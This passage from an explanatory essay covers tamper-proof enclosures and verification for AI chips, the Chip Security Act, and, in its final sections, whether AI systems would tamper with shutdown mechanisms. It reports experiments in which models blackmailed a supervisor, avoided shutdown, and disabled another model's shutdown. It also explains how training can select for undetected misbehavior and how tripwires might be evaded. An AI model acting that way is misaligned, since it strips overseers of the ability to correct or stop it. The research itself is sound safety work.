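They don't recommend the exchange for guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the part that handles licenses could let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. An enclosure's designer might also leave a weakness in it, but would have trouble exploiting that weakness without access to the rival's data center.

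Even a perfect enclosure would cover only one kind of violation. A country could compromise the factory that makes the devices, or divert some of them to a secret data center before working on them. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for and report such efforts, as they do with nuclear weapons programs. This would add a chance of detection that a tamperer couldn't reduce by studying the enclosure's sensors. In the earlier model of concealment, such a check made a harsh response a much better deterrent.

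### Getting the heat out

The security modules that banks use don't produce much heat, but Nvidia's B200 accelerator can give off 1,200 watts, about 40 times the 30 watts that Götte and Scheuermann estimated for a processor in a sealed enclosure. A rack of 72 such chips would produce more than 86 kilowatts, not counting other equipment.

The enclosure can run between the chip and its cooler, in which case the protective layer has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. It can also surround both, but then the heat has to leave through the wall, so an air-cooled enclosure needs openings that could also admit a tool. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests filling the openings with a metal-coated foam that has no straight path through it, and using radio waves to detect whether anyone has disturbed it.

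Moving air can interfere with radio sensing, as a computer's fan did in the desktop tests described earlier. A rack has far stronger cooling, so the method may not work there.

Some newer racks, such as Nvidia's NVL72, need liquid cooling because they fit many accelerators into a small space. The pipes could pass through a protected opening in the wall of the protected space. Alternatively, liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside that space and pass its heat to a second loop at the boundary. This would keep the data center's coolant out, but a leak or failed pump inside would be difficult to repair.

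### Repairs and the number of chips per enclosure

An enclosure is most secure if nobody opens it after the manufacturer closes it. This is practical for a small module, but a rack holds dozens of expensive accelerators, and some will fail. The table shows how the size of the enclosure affects the owner and the tamperer. It uses three invented figures: 5% of accelerators fail each year, a tamperer needs 1,000 accelerators, and opening each enclosure carries an independent 1% chance of detection.

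| Accelerators per enclosure | Chance that all still work after a year | Enclosures the tamperer must open | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1,000 | More than 99.9% |
| 8 | 66% | 125 | 72% |
| 72 | 2.5% | 14 | 13% |

Large enclosures are worse than small ones because at least one accelerator inside almost always breaks within a year. A tamperer also gains many accelerators from each success and has more surface in which to find a flaw.

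Spare accelerators would reduce the need for repairs. If eight of the 72 accelerators were spares, the enclosure would have a 99% chance of keeping at least 64 working for a year. About 13 would fail over four years, however, so the owner would need more spares or a way to service the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne note that spares suit the NVL72, whose accelerators connect through central switches. In the grid that Google uses for its TPU accelerators, a single failure makes data harder to route.

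If a 72-accelerator enclosure had the same false-alarm rate as an eight-accelerator one, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would still lose an average of about 25 to false alarms in 90 days. But the losses would come in fewer, larger incidents. The owner would have about a 71% chance of losing none, and would otherwise lose at least 72.

Even so, large enclosures would probably reach data centers sooner. An enclosure around a standard tray or rack needs fewer changes for each accelerator model, and fewer of the connections inside it need encryption. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimated that encrypting data that crosses the boundary would take about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network and about 3% for the fast links between accelerators. If the accelerator's memory lay outside the boundary, encrypting its traffic would take about 11%, though dedicated circuits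 could reduce this.

As a rough guide, an extra cost of 1% to 2% is considered acceptable in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% if there is high-level support. An enclosure that leaves the memory outside might therefore be too expensive for anything but a major agreement. A small enclosure inside a larger one would offer better protection than either alone, because an attacker would have to get tools through the outer wall before starting on the inner one.

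### What exists in 2026

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centers companies were planning. But they estimated that building the hardware into new accelerators would take longer, with one to four years to change all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier development. Even if manufacturers had started when the estimate appeared in April 2025, the process would finish between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Earlier deployment would have to rely on added components, firmware or software.

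Software protection is the furthest along. Confidential computing uses the walled-off areas of a processor described earlier to keep data private and sign records of the loaded software. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on ways to use these signed records to show credibly how a developer trained a model. But in 2025 Nvidia didn't claim its version would resist sophisticated physical tampering. Mainstream confidential-computing chips lack the tamper-responsive casing of an HSM, and research published in 2025 showed that physical access could undermine their attestation.

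That may still be good enough for domestic rules, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them, but it is a poor basis for an agreement between states. Someone with physical access who can keep the signatures valid has no internal alarm to avoid and only needs to hide the work from people. Confidential computing also doesn't stop a developer from running other software without checks, so it can support claims about past use but can't enforce a promise.

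Tamper-responsive hardware exists, but not at this scale. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* reports that only four devices had the top FIPS 140 rating in April 2025, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. These are cryptographic modules, and engineers would have to adapt their protection to much larger and hotter equipment. A flexHEG prototype takes detailed power measurements, but this tests a way to monitor an accelerator rather than seal it.

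Other work aims to protect model weights from thieves. RAND, an American research institute, proposed a scale of security levels in 2024 whose highest level, SL5, is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. An SL5 standard followed in May 2026, and in August RAND published a design for secure inference data centers, where companies would run trained models. The developer normally wants this protection to work, so its own guards can help. A regulator who suspects the developer can't rely on those guards and would need equipment and inspectors that the developer doesn't control.

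O'Gara and colleagues drew up their research agenda after an August 2024 workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The agenda treats tamper protection as one of several unsolved problems. A mechanism also has to keep trade secrets private, suit different chips and network layouts, and not cost too much or take too long to deploy. The agenda covers the parts that these mechanisms would need, including secure meters, memory, clocks, power sources and counters that can't run backward. Attackers could target many of these parts instead if the casing around the chip were harder to attack.

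For the casing, their suggestions include the battery-free enclosures, cross-checking sensors and extended security standards discussed earlier. They want researchers to start before governments decide which rules to adopt, because hardware takes years to change. This seems right, especially for the enclosure. Regulators could write a rule in months, but they would have little idea how severe a response to require until someone had measured how often the sensors fail.

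### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Congress has taken up, is much less ambitious. It would require checks on whether exported AI chips have been diverted to a prohibited destination. Representative Bill Huizenga filed its most detailed recent text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026).

The amendment lets the Commerce Department choose among several "chip security mechanisms." One is a periodic audit or inventory at the site where the chips are supposed to be. Another is a regular statement that all the chips are accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company or another organization that Commerce considers reliable. A US company would have to show that it kept continuous control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. Commerce could also require the kind of location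 check described earlier, or approve another mechanism that works as well. The requirement could vary by region and company according to the risk of smuggling.

The rules would apply only to data-center AI chips sent abroad. The Commerce Department would have to meet a series of deadlines.

| Time after the bill becomes law | What Commerce must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Must report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
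| 270 days | Must publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Must require a mechanism on exported chips and issue a final rule |
| 2 years | Must report on possible improvements, and then again each year for three years |
| Up to about 4 years | May require improvements from the first of these reports |

If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the first requirements would be due at the end of 2027, and improved ones might not arrive until late 2030. Rehman, who has no legal background and says the critique is not deeply researched, objects to these delays. The 2025 text allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms and would have made Commerce require the improvements it found appropriate.

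The duty to report tampering has also weakened. The original Senate text required reports of tampering and attempted tampering. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 still called for a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement, but under the June amendment the rule "may include" one. Commerce could therefore require location checks without requiring anyone to report signs of tampering.

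The amendment doesn't provide for shutdown. It states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism," or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. This removes any obligation to require such measures but doesn't clearly ban them. Still, Commerce would have little reason to start with a tamper-responsive enclosure, so location checks would depend on whatever protection the chip already had.

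Later assessments could be more useful for physical security because Commerce would have to examine ways to prevent tampering and estimate the cost of getting around them on a large scale. Petrie and Aarne couldn't supply that figure for flexHEG enclosures.

### What a smuggler would hide

When a device only reports tampering, without shutting down, the main penalty falls on people the US government can reach. A dealer who diverts accelerators to China could lose future supplies or face prosecution, but the buyer still has working chips. The dealer wants the chips to appear to be in the approved place, at least until the buyer has paid and the diversion is hard to trace. The buyer may not care if the chips stop reporting after that.

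Each permitted mechanism gives the dealer something different to hide. A location check gives the dealer a reason to fake replies or copy the signing key. An audit gives the dealer a reason to borrow similar chips, or to move the real ones back before a predictable visit. Rehman complains that the bill requires audits to be periodic but does not require them to be random. If Commerce relies on a company's statement, the dealer might only need to mislead the employees who count the chips.

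The amendment would also allow reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before a failure had to be reported. Honest owners need this time because networks and firmware fail, but a dealer could also use it to pass off a missing chip as a technical fault. A longer repair period makes false accusations less likely but gives the dealer more time to disappear.

If a diverted chip shut down whenever it failed a location check, the buyer would have to fake the replies for years or disable the check without setting off a response. Smuggling would be less profitable, but physical tampering would be more worthwhile, and a buyer with a large laboratory might be better at it than the dealer. Compared with shutdown, reporting alone gives less reason to tamper with the chip and more reason to deceive the people tracking it.

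A reporting rule could still work well if most smuggling depends on dealers who fear being caught. O'Gara and colleagues add that honest owners could benefit by proving cheaply that they still have their chips. Governments might then have less reason to extend export controls to more countries. The amendment asks Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips with these mechanisms, which could give buyers a reason to cooperate. O'Gara and colleagues caution that governments might need extremely high confidence before removing existing controls.

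### Objections and progress in Congress

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment.

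Nvidia's own actions are better evidence than Foster's recollection. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia now requires overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, so some kind of location check is probably practical for cooperative customers. The requirement doesn't show that the check would work against a customer who wanted to deceive Nvidia, and the company wouldn't elaborate when asked whether its tool could prevent smuggling.

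The amendment partly addresses another objection, that the rules could drive customers to foreign chips. Commerce could waive the rules only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflicted with national security interests, and that its other powers hadn't solved the problem. It would have to send Congress a detailed numerical analysis at least 30 days before the waiver.

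The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In July 2026, Senate negotiators planned to add it to their defense bill with two other measures, one on chip sales to China and one on chipmaking equipment (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026, posted by Senator Banks's office). The Chinese government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On July 22 the House passed its own defense bill 219 to 206, but the Senate's version had stalled (MeriTalk).

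On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the three measures to the final bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as the last approval the negotiators needed. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Politico, says only that it was the first time he had signaled support. Faisal reported on December 4 that congressional leaders could release the bill's text within days. The Chip Security Act was still not law, and its reporting duty and limits on kill switches could change before a final vote.

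### The proposals compared

The table compares the Chip Security Act with the main technical proposals. The last column lists what a tamperer would still have good reason to hide if each worked roughly as intended.

| Proposal | What it detects | Response | Who controls the response | Cost of an error | Concealment still worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Unexpected software, but not reliably physical tampering | Attestation fails | Whoever checks the attestation | The chip loses trust until someone rechecks it | Physical tampering that keeps the signatures valid |
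| flexHEG with a tamper-evident enclosure | Broken rules and marks on the casing | Certificates stop or lose their value, and inspectors investigate | Inspectors and the parties relying on the certificates | An honest owner faces a closer inspection | Repairing the casing before anyone looks |
| flexHEG with permanent disablement | Broken rules and tampering in progress | Work stops after a broken rule, and tampering ruins the accelerator | The device, under rules that the named parties approve | From one accelerator to a whole rack | Avoiding the sensor, and hiding practice on other devices |
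| Offline licensing | A missing or used-up license | The chip halts or slows down | The license issuer | Chips stand idle until a license arrives | Making the meter undercount |
| MIRI's data-center inspections | Hidden connections and altered equipment | Inspectors report a violation | Inspectors and the governments behind them | Delays and dismantled hardware | Altering a few parts that are hard to examine |
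| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Chips diverted to prohibited destinations | A report to Commerce, if the final rule requires one | Commerce | Repairs, paperwork or an investigation | Making chips appear to be in the approved place until the dealer is safe |

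## When the AI system itself might do the tampering

The proposals for AI chips mostly assume that a person, a company or a state would do the tampering. But an AI system running on the chips might also have a reason to interfere with a mechanism that could shut it down. Whether it would have a reason to hide the interference depends on whether shutdown counts as a loss to the system, which its designers may partly control.

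### What a mesh can't sense

An AI model could open a casing only through people or machines, perhaps by persuading a technician or directing a robot. A tamper mesh would respond to their drill or probe as it would to any other intruder's.

There is some evidence that models will try to avoid shutdown by influencing people. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

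A model might also tamper through software, which a mesh doesn't sense. Researchers used ordinary commands to make bank modules reveal their keys, and a model that changed a chip's firmware would also leave the casing intact. A stronger enclosure wouldn't help, but a separate guarantee processor, as in a flexHEG, might if the model couldn't change that processor's software too.

### Tripwires

Another option is to monitor the system. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses tripwires, which shut a system down when a check finds something dangerous. According to *From: Superintelligence*, a set of notes on the book, a tripwire constantly runs diagnostic tests that the system might not know about. These tests can look for attempts to escape containment, dangerous abilities, or changes in the system's strategies and final goals.

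A tripwire needs a threshold, so its designers face the same tradeoff between missed detections and false alarms as the designers of a mesh. They also have to consider that the AI system might learn what triggers the tripwire.

### Why a system might avoid the alarm

The concealment argument applies to an AI system if three things are true:

1. The system prefers to keep running, or has a goal that shutdown would set back.
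2. It understands what triggers the shutdown.
3. It can act on that knowledge.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, counts a system as preferring one option to another if it would reliably choose the first, so a preference here doesn't have to involve feelings.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, defend the first premise by arguing that a system pursuing almost any goal can achieve more of it by continuing to operate, and so has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. Threatening to destroy the system may not remove that incentive. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The AI could still misbehave if it first gained control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

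Soares and colleagues also doubt that penalties for deception would solve the problem. A system that still had a reason to mislead its programmers would look for deceptions that the penalty didn't cover. They would rather remove the system's reason to search, even if the search seemed likely to fail. Their objection to penalties is close to the argument that punishing detected tampering encourages concealment.

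Thorstad thinks the first premise needs much more support. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so it won't necessarily resist shutdown just because survival helps with one of them. An urgent request to stop could also convince it that continuing would do harm. A formal argument holds that most goals favor avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that counting possible goals reveals little about how a particular system will behave.

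These objections are reasonable, but Thorstad's point about requests applies less strongly to tripwires. An automatic alarm gives no reasons and is sometimes wrong, so a system might learn less from it than from a person who explains the danger. The second and third premises also become more plausible as systems grow more capable.

### Selection without a preference

Training could produce hidden misbehavior even in a system that had no preference about shutdown. Developers train a model by reinforcing behavior that scores well. If they penalize only the misbehavior they detect, training may reinforce the misbehavior they miss.

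Suppose a model initially behaves well in 90% of its attempts at a task, misbehaves conspicuously in 9% and misbehaves quietly in 1%. A check catches 90% of the conspicuous misbehavior and 10% of the quiet misbehavior, and each round of training reduces each kind of misbehavior by the share the check catches. After three rounds, the model misbehaves in about 0.8% of attempts, but about 99% of that misbehavior is quiet.

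Training has helped a lot in this example. But suppose misbehavior scores 20% better than honest work when nobody catches it. Quiet misbehavior then grows by 8% per round relative to honest work and overtakes it after about 60 rounds, even if the model doesn't know the check exists.

Researchers have found in experiments with language models that penalizing detected misbehavior can leave misbehavior that the detector misses. The same could happen if developers retrained a model every time it set off a tripwire. As with a tamper log, an end to the alarms would be poor evidence of safety without a separate check, and here the check would have to be one that the developers had never used in training.

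### Making shutdown cost the system nothing

One reply to the concealment argument is to make the system indifferent to shutdown. Suppose a system expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if someone presses its shutdown button. If the chance of a press is 20%, the system would give up as much as 20 units to eliminate that risk. If its designers instead credit it with 100 units whenever someone presses the button, it expects 100 either way. It then has no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown, or to hide tampering from an alarm.

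Soares and colleagues examine a version of this idea that Armstrong developed. Let U_N be the value of the system's normal goal and U_S the value of shutting down properly. If someone presses the button, the system receives U_S plus an adjustment:

f = E(U_N if nobody presses the button) − E(U_S if someone does)

E stands for the expected value given what the system has done so far. The adjustment has to change with the system's prospects. Otherwise, a stroke of luck could again make shutting down worse for the system than continuing to run.

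An indifferent system won't make any effort to keep the shutdown mechanism working, either. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system that writes software to control construction machinery. It wouldn't accept even a small inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't make an effort to report a broken tamper sensor.

The AI system might also cause its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If the system arranges for the button to be pressed after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The adjustment then gives the system 10 units after tails too, which raises its average to 10.

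Thornley instead proposes training a system to prefer one possible future to another only if shutdown comes at the same time in both. If the shutdown times differ, the system would choose at random. Together with some other conditions, this implies that the system never makes a sacrifice to change when shutdown is likely to happen. Resisting shutdown almost always uses resources that could have gone toward the system's goals, so Thornley expects such a system to resist only by accident, or openly and with few resources. For instance, it might build a factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient site.

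However, removing this system's incentive to hide from shutdown also means that the threat of shutdown wouldn't deter it from misbehaving. Suppose it can either earn $1 legally, with a 1% chance of shutdown before the next step, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it isn't shut down, it earns another $100. Working legally brings in $100 on average and stealing only about $3. But stealing pays $1 more for any given shutdown time, so the system steals.

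Thornley replies that people could shut the system down and retrain it not to steal, though they would have to notice the theft first. He also suggests that people could refuse to trade with systems they catch resisting shutdown. The system would care about that penalty, which might give it a reason to hide again.

Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tried this kind of training on two small language models, then tested them on 500 questions in which delaying shutdown had a downside. The average probability of choosing to delay fell from 62% to 30% in one model and from 42% to 23% in the other. This is encouraging, but the questions were multiple-choice, and one model became less likely to delay shutdown even when it should have. Thorstad objects that the approach reduces performance, because a neutral system chooses at random between a short run and a long one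 even if the long one would achieve far more.

### A system that wants to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers would make shutdown hard to reach, then allow it once the system had done useful work. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. A system that learned to hack would open the safe and turn itself off, so the button would serve as a tripwire.

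An AI system that wanted to be shut down would have a reason to set off a tamper alarm openly. If disturbing a tamper-detection mesh triggered a shutdown, the system might ask a technician to disturb it. A harsh response therefore encourages concealment only if the tamperer wants to avoid that response.

But the system would then set off the alarm whenever that was easier than working, so the alarm would be poor evidence of an outside attack. If the response destroyed the accelerator, the owner would lose expensive hardware each time. Soares and colleagues raise the more serious problem that the system might deliberately do harm so that people would shut it down.

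Goldstein and Robinson answer that designers could make misbehavior a slower route to shutdown than honest work. The designers might cut a misbehaving system's computing power until it could do almost nothing, even to hasten its shutdown. If the system still shut down too early, they could improve its surroundings and try again. This seems workable for a weak system, but a more capable one might do serious harm before anyone slowed it down.

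Even a shutdown-seeking system might resist some kinds of control. It could oppose attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because losing that goal would make shutdown less likely. Training could also teach it to value pressing the shutdown button rather than shutting down, which would give it a reason to disable the button so that it could keep pressing it. Tripwires are most needed for dangerous systems that behave well during tests so that people will release them, but Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their proposal doesn't really help with such systems.

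### What the experiments found

In 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published tests in which thirteen models solved a series of math problems. Partway through, the models received notice that requesting the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and kept answering problems 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

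In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that unclear instructions explain such results better than a drive to survive. In its version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. This rose to 84% when the instructions told it to comply, and to 100% when they also made clear how to comply and that shutdown took priority. Gemini's output often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. When the message arrived after Gemini had finished the task, it complied every time.

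This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in that test. But a model that avoids shutdown to finish its work still has a reason to avoid setting off a tamper alarm. A reply to DeepMind's post made this point in more general terms. The reason a model avoids shutdown matters more when choosing a remedy, since clear instructions might not restrain a system with a goal of its own.

DeepMind also came close to testing whether a harsher response matters. It told Gemini that shutdown would mean being wiped and replaced by a newer model, and compliance stayed at 100% over another 1,000 runs. However, the clear instructions were still in place and may have hidden any effect of the harsher response.

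Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had worked well with. Dawn Song, whose team ran the tests, said the prompts hadn't stressed the importance of completing a task. A tripwire might therefore have to withstand interference from systems other than the one it monitors.

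In the newest study, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of software work and tested how seven models responded, running 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. Some continued even after confirming the signature, often to finish their work.

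The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures, and another in which they hid fake shutdown requests in the data the models read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Didn't comply, with signatures | Didn't comply, without signatures | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
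| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some failures to comply with requests to stop may be sensible caution, because a model that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. Most models complied more often when they could check who was asking.

These figures don't show how often models interfere with shutdown in ordinary use. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the experiments use stylized situations, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody has real-world rates. Biyani and colleagues made their tests more realistic by using recorded conversations with developers, but they measured only what a model did after receiving a request, so a model that had manipulated its operator into never sending one would have counted as fully compliant.
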